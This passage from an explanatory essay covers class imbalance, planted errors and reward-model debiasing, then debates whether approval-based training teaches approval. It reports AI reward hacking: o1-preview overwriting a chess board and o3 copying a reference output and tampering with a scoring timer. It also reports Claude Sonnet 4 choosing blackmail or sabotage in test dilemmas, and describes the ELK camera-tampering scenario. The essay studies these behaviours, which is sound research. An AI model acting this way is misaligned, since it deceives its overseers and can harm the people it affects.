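Suppose the publisher copies each of the 100 typo pages 99 times, so that half of the training pages contain a typo. Always answering "No typos found" is now right only half the time, so the typo model with two adjustable numbers starts learning from the detector's flag immediately, without first learning to give that constant answer.

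The trained model will also behave as if half of all pages had typos, but a subtraction corrects this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. By Bayes's rule, the logarithm of the odds that a page has a typo is

ln(probability of this evidence on a typo page / probability of it on a clean page) + ln(π/(1 − π)).

Only the last term depends on the base rate. It is zero when half the pages have typos and ln(1/99) ≈ −4.6 when 1% do, so subtracting 4.6 from the model's log-odds adjusts them to the real base rate.

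| Page | Log-odds after balanced training | Probability | Log-odds minus 4.6 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 3.8 | 98% | −0.8 | 31% |
| Not flagged | −2.3 | 9% | −6.9 | 0.1% |

Training on the original pages eventually produces the same probabilities as resampling and then correcting, so resampling changes what the model learns first but adds no information. If nobody corrects the probabilities and the threshold stays at 50%, the model will flag all 288 pages, as if missing a typo were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

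Reweighting multiplies the loss on each typo page by 99 instead of copying the page. The average loss is the same, but most batches of 32 still contain no typo page, and a batch that does contain one produces a very large step. Resampling, which copies the pages, puts typo pages in nearly every batch. Francazi and colleagues needed equal numbers of each class in each batch, or a correction for the noise, to stop performance on the rare class from getting worse at first.

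Neither method helps when examples are scarce. Ninety-nine copies of 100 pages are still only 100 different pages, which a network can memorise. Discarding 9,800 clean pages also gives an even split, but leaves only 200 pages to learn from.

Balancing the data also works for policies and graders, and it kept the mathematics verifier from answering "False" to everything. But a policy that answers in words doesn't output log-odds that can be corrected afterward. If it learns on balanced pages to report every page the detector would flag, it will also report those pages in the publisher's office, where 69% of the reports will be wrong.

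### Starting at the base rate, and focal loss

Programs that detect objects in images face a similar imbalance, because nearly every location they check is background. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) recommends setting up such a model to predict a low probability for the rare class at the start, such as 1%, which made early training more stable. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) gives the starting bias as −ln((1 − π)/π), where π is that starting probability, or −4.6 for the typo task. It also exempts the bias from weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's adjustable numbers towards zero.

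With this bias, the typo model starts at the best constant prediction instead of having to learn it. Its loss starts at 0.056 rather than 0.693, and the weight on the detector's flag moves in the right direction from the first step. But the probability for flagged pages still takes about 260 steps to reach 7%, compared with 270 from the usual start, because the weight changes slowly when so few pages contain typos.

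Focal loss reduces the influence of pages that the model already handles well. If q is the probability the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ ln q,

where γ is usually 2. A clean page with q = 0.99 has its ordinary log loss multiplied by 0.0001, and a typo page with q = 0.01 has its loss multiplied by 0.98. Once the clean pages are easy, they almost disappear from training.

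Focal loss also distorts the probabilities. With γ = 2, the best constant probability of a typo rises from 1% to about 15%, and the best probability for flagged pages rises from 31% to about 43%. Both are below 50%, so at that threshold the model would still answer "no typos found" for every page.

Older object detectors handled the imbalance in two stages. A filter first cut the possible locations to one or two thousand likely ones, and a second model classified those. If the publisher used the old detector as the filter, the second model would receive 288 pages, 31% of them with typos. It would never receive the 10 pages with typos that the detector misses.

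### Planting errors

A program can create new examples by inserting typos into clean pages. Adding a typo to 4,950 of these pages would give 5,050 pages with typos and 4,950 clean ones. Because the program records each typo it inserts, the new labels include typos that a proofreader would overlook.

The model may learn patterns in the program's edits. If the program always swaps two neighbouring letters, the model can do almost perfectly by looking for swapped letters, and it won't learn to detect doubled words. If the program leaves an extra space wherever it edits, the model may be able to look for those spaces without learning anything about spelling.

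OpenAI has used planted errors both to test and to train critique models, which describe the flaws in another model's work. For its 2022 paper *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, people wrote summaries with subtle, deliberate flaws. Readers noticed the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with a model's critiques. The models were better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at pointing out the flaw.

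CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code, learned mostly from planted bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors edited bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each one as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model for the critic.

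McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because many ordinary answers contain no serious bugs, and partly because contractors could judge a critique more consistently when they knew what it should have found. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even on natural bugs. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those from ChatGPT 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made and an earlier reviewer had caught. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), this was partly because CriticGPT made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems.

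CriticGPT was also useful outside code. It looked for problems in training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When it found one, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly.

But the planted bugs shaped which errors CriticGPT reported. McAleese and colleagues found that the version without an added search step learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. They had also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check whether the editing left obvious traces. Small classifiers did poorly, so it probably didn't. Larger ones did better, but they may have been recognising the bugs themselves.

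### Planted errors against natural ones

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison of real and planted bugs. Twelve language models reviewed hardware designs written as code, one version at a time, without running them. For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real bug made by a language model, and a version in which a program had changed one operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that the planted bugs were easier to catch because each changed one visible symbol, while the real ones were in code that a model had generated to look right.

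These models had no special training on planted bugs, so the difference shows only that planted bugs are easier to find. False alarms were a bigger problem, as the models rejected the correct version about a fifth of the time. The planted bugs gave no new information about false alarms because both comparisons used the same correct version.

The gap looks far larger in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which tested five language models on reviewing software changes. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the typical change was 5 lines long for planted bugs and 117 for real ones, and a program had used the fixes to estimate where the real bugs were. The same model scored 0.364 on another set of real changes, for which people had written the expected comments, so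 poor labels may account for much of the drop. One of the three researchers works for a company that sells code review.

Models trained on planted errors can fail on natural ones even when the two look alike. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted wrong steps into worked solutions and trained small models to point out and correct them. On small Sudoku puzzles, one model recognised 94% of planted errors but 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, another model recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. The first model recognised 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%.

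For multiplication, the program that planted the errors could reproduce over 95% of the natural ones exactly, so missing types of error cannot explain this result. Wu and colleagues think the context matters, since natural errors occur at the steps where a model tends to go wrong, while planted ones are scattered at random. The natural errors also came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions, so the result may apply less to a typo finder, which checks other people's writing.

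In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer when a model checked human-written text. They had a language model insert false claims into reviews of scientific papers, following a detailed list of error types, and trained a detector on the results. Experts had identified 20 false claims in 1,161 real reviews, none of them inserted, and the detector found all 20. With only 20 cases, its true recall could still be as low as about 83%. Changing which language model inserted the errors barely affected the detector's scores, although all the inserters followed the same list.

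The detector also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without a false claim. If the 20 false claims were in 20 different reviews, it raised about 252 false alarms and had a precision of 7%. It would then be right on about 78% of the reviews, while always answering "no false claims" would be right on 98%.

Using several inserters is a sensible precaution because they differ in more than style. *FLAWS* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to plant errors in scientific papers, and its first filter for easy errors removed about 16% of Gemini's errors and 81% of GPT-5's. Another precaution is to have the inserting program make harmless edits to the clean pages, such as swapping one correct word for another, so that signs of editing don't reveal which pages have typos.

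### Pairs that differ only in the typo

If the training set contains both a page and a copy with a planted typo, the two pages share a publisher, a length and a printer's ornament. A rule that uses only those features must give both pages the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. Such pages are called counterfactual pairs because each shows what the other would be with the typo added or removed.

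With these pairs, a reward model also gains nothing by always favouring the stock reassurance, "no typos found". The answer that reports "recieve" is labelled as better on the page with that typo, while the reassurance is labelled as better than the same report on the original page. Since the reassurance wins exactly half of the comparisons, the best fixed bonus for it is zero, and the reward model can do better than chance only by checking the page.

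Pairing each page with a copy that contains an inserted typo makes natural shortcuts useless. But it makes any trace left by the program that inserts the typo an even better clue, because the trace and the typo are the only differences between the two pages.

Someone making pairs that differ only on the surface, such as an answer with and without bold text, has to decide which surface features to change. Planting a typo doesn't require that decision, only knowing what a typo is.

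### Penalising reliance on shortcuts

Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, adds two terms to the pairwise loss. Developers first choose features and a way to measure each one. Ye and colleagues measured length and vocabulary variety with simple rules, and used GPT-4o to score answers for features such as sycophancy.

The first term measures how similar the two answers in a pair are on the listed features, from close to 0 when they are very different to close to 1 when they are alike. PRISM subtracts a small multiple of it from the score difference, so the reward model must separate similar answers by a slightly wider margin. In those pairs, the listed features cannot explain the preference. The second term is the squared correlation between the reward and each feature, added up over a batch of answers. A reward model that scores long answers higher therefore has a higher loss, whatever the labels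 are.

PRISM scored 87.8% on the original RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model of the same size and 87.0% for the best competing method. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the rewards it assigned had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while a standard model's rewards correlated strongly with length.

Its average accuracy on RM-Bench was 71.0%, the highest in the comparison. But on the "Hard" questions, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 46.9%, below both the 50% expected from guessing and an older model's 53.0%. Evidently, style can still mislead a reward model after its correlation with a few listed features is removed. The list also included helpfulness, which a good reward should track.

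A correlation penalty would harm the grader on the typo task unless the data were balanced first. On the original pages, "no typos found" is nearly always the right answer, so a perfect grader's scores correlate at 0.98 with whether that answer was given, and the penalty would push the grader away from correct scores. With equal numbers of clean and typo pages, a perfect grader's correlation is zero, and the penalty affects only a grader that gives "no typos found" a fixed bonus.

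DynaCF, which Liu and colleagues developed, gives less weight to training pairs that the reward model seems to be ranking by their surface. For each pair, a program makes versions of the preferred answer with plainer formatting, less repetition or a more neutral tone. Let m be the original score difference and m′ the difference after an edit. The sensitivity s is the average of |m − m′|, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. The pair's weight in the loss is

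max(0.1, 1 − s).

If removing the formatting changes the score difference by 0.5, the pair counts half as much as usual. The pair's weight has a lower limit of 0.1, which keeps every pair in the training set.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Standard training | DynaCF |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions, 4-billion-parameter model | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| Hard questions, 8-billion-parameter model | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| All questions, 4 billion | 69.0% | 73.1% |
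| All questions, 8 billion | 72.2% | 74.2% |

The gains on hard questions only bring the smaller model up to the level of guessing. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard questions fell to 38.5%, worse than with no weights. An untrained reward model has no shortcuts yet, so its sensitivity does little to predict which pairs will cause trouble later. Recalculating the weights throughout training slowed it by about a tenth. Adding the edited answers to the training data as extra pairs did slightly worse than using them only to set the weights.

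DynaCF, like training on paraphrases, would probably not remove the bonus for the stock reassurance. Lowering weights also cannot add evidence that is missing from the data. If every page with a typo also has the ornament, the training has no better pair to rely on.

These remedies ask for different kinds of knowledge in advance:

| Remedy | What developers must know | Must they name the shortcut? |
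|---|---|---|
| Resampling, reweighting, focal loss | Which pages are typo pages | No |
| Starting bias | The base rate | No |
| Planted typos and paired pages | What a typo is | No |
| PRISM | Which features to penalise and how to measure them | Yes |
| DynaCF | Which edits change only the surface | Yes, but only in broad categories |

The correction that Fein and colleagues subtracted from reward models also requires someone to identify the bias first. Training on paraphrases doesn't require this, but it only addresses shortcuts based on features that paraphrasing changes.

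### Paying for typos instead of verdicts

Developers can also change what the grader rewards. Suppose a report such as "recieve, line 14" earns 1 point if it is right and loses c points if it is wrong, while "no typos found" earns nothing. If a report has a probability p of being right, making it pays off when

p > c/(1 + c).

Assume that each of the detector's flags points to a particular word, and that all 90 hits point to the right one.

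| Cost of a false alarm, c | Best policy with the detector's information | Typos found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report something on every page | 90 or slightly more | About 9,900 |
| 1/3 | Report the 288 flagged words | 90 | 198 |
| 1 | Never report anything | 0 | 0 |

The policy reports flagged words as long as the penalty for a false alarm is less than 90/198, or about 0.45 points. If the penalty is zero, nothing discourages the policy from inventing typos. If it is 1, the incentives are the same as when the grader gave a point for every correct verdict, since a report on a flagged page again earns 0.375 points less than silence. Removing the reward for "no typos found" therefore helps only if the penalty for a false alarm is also reduced.

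On balanced training pages, the penalty must be 99 times higher to produce the same behaviour, so a penalty of 1/3 becomes 33. The higher penalty provides a correction that a policy answering in words cannot get from its log-odds.

However, the training method can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a single false report among eight answers to a clean page has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.1 points or 33. Developers who want the size to matter must drop that division or adjust the mix of pages.

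Asking for the location also stops lucky verdicts from earning points. A policy that answers "typo" at random is right on 1% of pages. If it must name the misspelled word on a 300-word page, it is right about once in 30,000 tries. Mahmud's results show that a model can reject a buggy design without correctly explaining why. Across the models, 94% of the 1,309 correct rejections came with an explanation that named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%.

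Planting typos in a text makes it easier to grade a policy when it reports nothing, because the designer knows which typos it missed. Suppose a correct report earns 1 point, a false alarm loses c points, and a missed typo loses m points. If p is the probability that a suspected typo is real, the policy scores better on average by reporting it when p > c/(1 + c + m). Raising m lowers this threshold, so a designer can encourage reports while still penalizing false alarms.

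McAleese and colleagues, who developed CriticGPT, could adjust a similar setting, the size of a bonus for each passage a critique highlighted. Their search procedure added these bonuses to the reward model's score and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus led to critiques that caught more bugs but also made more false claims. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

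Itemised grading can still go wrong if the grader checks the items badly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that this checker newly marked as met and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with a weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Common mistakes included accepting answers that met only half of a two-part requirement and crediting claims that the answer only implied.

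Judges who ignored the criteria rated even the policy trained with the strong checker below the original model. That policy had improved mainly on criteria that reward an answer for including something, while its factual accuracy and concision declined. One would expect this from a grader that rewards each correct item but penalizes false or irrelevant ones too little. A typo report is simpler to check than a medical answer, but a weak grader could still accept an unusual surname or an old spelling as a typo.

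### Tests to run first

Before trying any of these remedies, developers can submit "no typos found" for every page and record the total reward. If a working detector earns less than that, as it does when each correct verdict earns one point, more training will not help. They should also score an answer that reports a typo on every page, because a change meant to discourage missed typos can easily end up rewarding false reports.

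The next test is recall on planted typos. A random sample of 100 pages contains about one natural typo, too few to measure recall. With 100 planted typos and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about six points. The test should report recall separately for misspellings, doubled words and real-word errors, since a high average could hide a gap like the one CriticGPT developed. Recall on natural typos will probably be lower, so the test should also include as many natural typos as careful readers can find. It should count false alarms separately, on pages those readers have checked.

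The last test needs a set of pages where the suspected shortcut fails. For the printer's ornament, half of the pages would have a typo and no ornament, and the other half an ornament and no typo. A model that relies entirely on the ornament will get all of them wrong, while one that ignores the page will get half of them right. If developers don't suspect a particular shortcut, they can keep all the pages from one printer, or all the typos inserted by one program, out of training and test on them. Lin and colleagues did this with reviews from two conferences. Training on one and testing on the other lowered F1 from 0.90 to 0.86 in one direction and made almost no difference in the other. Both were machine-learning conferences, though, so the test would not have revealed a shortcut common to the whole field.

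## Whether training on approval teaches approval instead of the task

Planted typos, paired pages and tests of recall all require someone to know where the typos are. For many tasks nobody has such an answer key, so developers reward the answers that people approve of. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, argue that a system trained this way will learn to win approval instead of doing the task. Versions of the argument differ, but most rest on some mix of four premises:

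1. Several rules fit the training signal.
2. Training favours the simplest rule that fits well.
3. The intended rule is not the simplest.
4. The rule that training finds first persists, or another unintended rule replaces it.

### What fails without each premise

If only one rule fits the training signal, whether training produces the intended rule depends on whether the signal is right. For example, pairing each page with a copy that contains a planted typo rules out shortcuts based on the publisher or the page length. But if the labels come from proofreaders who always overlook doubled words, the only rule that fits every label also overlooks them. Training can then produce an unintended rule even if it doesn't favor simpler rules.

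If training did not prefer simple rules, several rules could fit the data, and nobody could predict whether training would find the intended one or a different one. Networks tend to learn simple rules earlier, but definitions of "simple" agree only about the easiest and hardest rules. Anyone who argues that flattery is simpler than honesty has to say in what sense, and show that training favors rules that are simple in that sense.

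A preference for simple rules helps developers when the intended rule is the simplest. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on digits and ignored photographs, which would have been a success if the networks had been meant to use the digits.

A shortcut is only a stage of training if the model later replaces it with another rule, as some of Marty and colleagues' digit classifiers did with colour. Other classifiers stopped using the intended rule when trained on more data, so replacing a shortcut helps only if the new rule is the intended one.

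### Honesty and what the user believes

*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay in the 2025–26 series *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*, gives one of the most explicit recent versions of the argument. It describes a hypothetical chatbot with three parts: an actor that proposes text, a model that predicts how the user will reply, and a critic that scores the text. People reward answers that look harmless, helpful and honest, and the critic learns to predict that reward from the model's internal activity. The chatbot outputs only text that the critic scores highly.

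At first the critic may learn a crude signal, such as whether the model predicts that the user will say "amazing", but with more training it can use more complicated information. The model probably already detects when the proposed text differs from what it represents as true, because users react badly to statements they can tell are false. A critic that lowers the score when it detects such a difference would in effect reward honesty.

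But to predict replies, the model also has to represent what the user believes. A critic that penalises differences between the text and the user's beliefs would predict reward better. It would predict approval when the text repeats the user's mistake, and disapproval when the text is right but the user thinks it is wrong. The essay argues that this rule is about as complex as honesty. Training would therefore replace honesty with this rule, or never produce honesty.

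The claim about complexity rests on an informal comparison of two imagined circuits, and the essay says to take the analysis "with a grain of salt". But the argument can hold without this claim, because with enough data, training can favor a more accurate rule even if it is more complex.

One remedy in the essay is to instil good values early and then stop training the critic before it learns to value reward directly. But a publisher whose typo finder had settled on the stock reassurance would more likely need to train it for longer and on more pages.

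### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar choice with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault by predicting what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, then choosing actions whose predicted video people like. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

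People can label only the situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those labels perfectly. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

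If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on simplicity or some other preference. If people sometimes label the video wrongly, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favour the translator. Penalising complexity seems promising because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to locate some concepts inside the predictor. The penalty might still favour the simulator if the predictor is large, since translation may get harder as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same size. If a predictor worked in terms of atoms or fields, finding the diamond in its calculations might be more complicated than imitating a person. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK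 prize results*, considers rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues rejected a method if they could describe any plausible situation in which it would fail, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore give little indication of how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. In 2021 Christiano still put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

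They also thought that training could still produce an honest reporter despite a few bad labels if it already had some preference for honesty. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, the training should tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. To reduce errors, they suggested penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and having an AI critic point out how a person's judgement might be mistaken.

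### Why the two shortcuts need opposite conditions

The stock reassurance and the human simulator both win approval without doing the intended task, but for opposite reasons. Suppose proofreaders label the 10,000 pages and miss all 40 doubled words among the 100 typos.

| Rule | Pages where it matches the labels | Typo pages it reports |
|---|---|---|
| "No typos found" on every page | 9,940 | 0 |
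| Report every typo | 9,960 | 100 |
| Report only the typos that proofreaders notice | 10,000 | 60 |

The stock reassurance is simpler than the intended rule but matches fewer labels. Its advantage is greatest when data is scarce, training is short or the learner is bad at detecting typos. Imitating the proofreaders matches more labels than the intended rule does, and has the advantage once the learner can work out what they overlook. If describing their blind spot takes 1,000 extra bits, this happens at about 103,000 pages, according to the description-length formula.

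More data and a more capable learner therefore weaken the usual reassurance and can make it easier to imitate the proofreaders. A preference for simple rules has the opposite effect if imitation is the more complex rule. Neither evidence that networks begin with crude rules nor evidence that they outgrow them shows whether capable systems will end up imitating their judges.

### Whether fooling people is easier than doing the task

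One reply to the argument is that what a system learns from approval varies by task. It depends on how hard the task is, how hard the judges are to fool, how well they can check the answers, and how training generalises. If the task is to find spelling errors, a judge can check "recieve, line 14" in seconds, so a model would gain little by inventing errors. But persuading a judge that an economic policy is sound may be much easier than designing a sound one.

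A system's first attempts at deception would probably be clumsy, so people would catch and penalise many of them. The system might then become more honest in general, or it might learn to avoid only the kinds of deception that people catch. Those who make this reply accept that either could happen, and propose experiments to find out which.

Pessimists reply that evaluating an answer is often no easier than producing one, and that experiments lead to improvements only when someone notices the failures. If the judges share a false belief, or have no time to check citations, training will reward wrong answers and no one will notice. Critic models such as CriticGPT can help people notice more failures, but developers have to train those models on somebody's judgements too.

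### Whether simplicity favours the intended rule

A network can label a video of an apple by recognising the apple, as a person does, or by predicting what label a person would give. The two methods could give different labels if the video showed only a written offer of $100 for the label "apple". Christiano suggested in 2015 that a search for the shortest program would tend to find the method that predicts people, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the one that recognises apples. Simplicity might therefore favour either method, depending on how it is measured.

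Optimists also point out that networks can tolerate many wrong labels. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is the most common for each image. Pessimists reply that people's mistakes are often systematic, like overlooking doubled words. People notice such habits in one another, so a capable network should be able to learn them too.

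The two sides also disagree about what existing experiments show. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand, which learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. Optimists consider this weak evidence about language models, because the robot learned everything through reinforcement learning. A language model acquires most of its abilities from text, and developers then penalise it for drifting too far from that starting point.

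In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues varied this penalty while training a model to write summaries. As they weakened it, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less. A moderate penalty therefore prevented some reward hacking. Pessimists object that people also judged the final summaries, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that people consistently make. They also doubt that staying close to human text prevents flattery or deception, since human text contains plenty of both.

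### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers can avoid judging a model by the same flawed standard used to train it if they know the right answers and the teacher does not. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model trains on a weak model's labels, and researchers compare the stronger model's answers with the truth. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the 2023 result that started this research. A GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. If it had learned only to predict its teacher's labels, it would have performed no better than its teacher.

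According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the student inherits the parts of the teacher's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. Suppose one proofreader misses 40 of 100 typos at random, and another misses only 20, all doubled words. A student that can recognise typos but can't predict the first proofreader's random misses would learn that any given typo is more likely than not to be marked, and so could mark all 100. The second proofreader, though more accurate, could teach the student to ignore the 20 doubled words.

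Several explanations for the student's improvement suggest when it would fail. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists three from earlier work: the student can represent more than the teacher, stronger regularisation restrains the student, or training stops before the student fully absorbs the teacher's errors. If early stopping is the reason, longer training on the same labels could remove the benefit. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the improvement to features the student learned in pretraining, which the weak labels bring out.

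These experiments are the most direct evidence against the claim that a capable learner must copy its judge. But they differ from training on human approval because the weak model labels a fixed set of examples, so the student's answers can't persuade it as they can persuade a person who reads them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes what happened when researchers optimised a small language model, Llama-3-8b, for approval. They gave the model positive, negative or no information about a feature and recorded what it claimed. After RLHF, it made explicit claims far more often, especially when its internal estimate gave them little support. Deception increased more when the truth was unknown than when the model had negative information. The training clearly weakened the link between what the model claimed and what it had grounds to believe. The result doesn't establish whether the model had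 learned to predict what its judges would approve of or just to sound positive.

### Starting from human text

The critic in *What Values May an AI Learn?* starts with no human-like tendencies. The essay grants that current language models are different, and that starting from human reasoning is probably a big reason they are mostly nice.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of how training on approval could teach approval. While learning to predict text, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example shifts the Assistant toward the sort of character that would give that answer.

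This would explain why training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can lead it to say it wants to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. When researchers kept the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour didn't appear, because writing the code was now a sign of following instructions. A general preference for simple rules doesn't obviously predict this difference.

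If the account is right, the effect of a wrong reward depends on what the answer suggests about the character who gave it. Rewarding "no typos found" on a page with a glaring typo might make the model more careless or dishonest in general. The same reward on a page with a subtle typo might do little harm, since a conscientious proofreader could have missed it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which values the documents described. This strongly supports the premise that several rules fit the same training signal. It also suggests that what a model has already learned affects which rule it adopts, and that developers can influence this without changing the reward.

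The influence of human text may weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account describes AI assistants, and a commenter on *the persona selection model*, the forum version of their essay, asks what will happen once reinforcement learning uses more computing power than pretraining. Pretraining may also have less influence on a system's goals than on its knowledge. In the comments on *What Values May an AI Learn?*, one reader says that a world model has to match a detailed environment, while a critic has to match only a single number. Another replies that this number can convey a lot of information over a training run, especially if a capable model assigns it using detailed criteria.

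### Deliberate reward hacking

Some reward hacking by language models is too sophisticated to be a habit left over from early training. The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts hacks that older systems found by accident with newer ones in which models reason about how their work will be evaluated.

In one experiment, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes tried to win at chess by replacing the opposing chess program with a dummy, or by overwriting the board with a winning position. In another, o1-preview had to speed up a program that trains a model. After several failures, it wrote a version that copied an existing model and added random noise to simulate the effect of training. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 tried some form of reward hacking in 1% to 2% of its tasks. In one case, o3 copied the reference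 solution's output, described this in its code as a "cheating route", and later tampered with the timer that determined its score.

The METR figure suggests that o3 usually attempted the intended task and sometimes used another strategy, rather than always following a single unintended rule. The essay observes that many hacks come after a model has tried and failed to do the task normally. The typo finder, by contrast, gives its stock answer on every page.

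The essay gives two likely causes of hacking. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards persistence and creative solutions, and directly reinforces hacks whenever the grader is imperfect. The second is that models can now carry out hacks that were too difficult for them before 2024. More training and greater ability could therefore make hacking more common, though they would tend to eliminate a crude early shortcut. Most of the essay's examples come from programming tasks, where a program calculates the score, so they are good evidence that capable models exploit graders but weaker evidence that models learn to predict human approval.

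### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far different kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations. They placed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and tried to reduce how often it did so.

| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned choices in the test |
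|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the 30-million-token set without added reasoning reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the assistant refusing to misbehave. The results were even worse when Kutasov and colleagues selected examples with the reward model they used for RLHF. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these situations.

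Training on dilemmas like those in the test could reduce misbehaviour in the test without reducing it on separate automated audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such dilemmas. It almost never chose blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. The model trained on advice did better on the audits, although in its training data the user, not the assistant, faced the dilemma.

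One interpretation is that refusals alone are consistent with too many rules, including narrow ones that apply only to dilemmas that look familiar. Reasons give the model more information about which rule its developers intend. The quality of the reasons also matters. In the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%.

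Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mostly to gaps in safety training, not to earlier training having rewarded it. They think these gaps left the model to behave like an AI in a dramatic story. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Similar gains from documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Starting from human text can therefore cause or prevent misbehaviour, depending on which characters the model imitates.

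These experiments tested whether good examples generalise, while the argument about approval concerns training that rewards bad answers. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.
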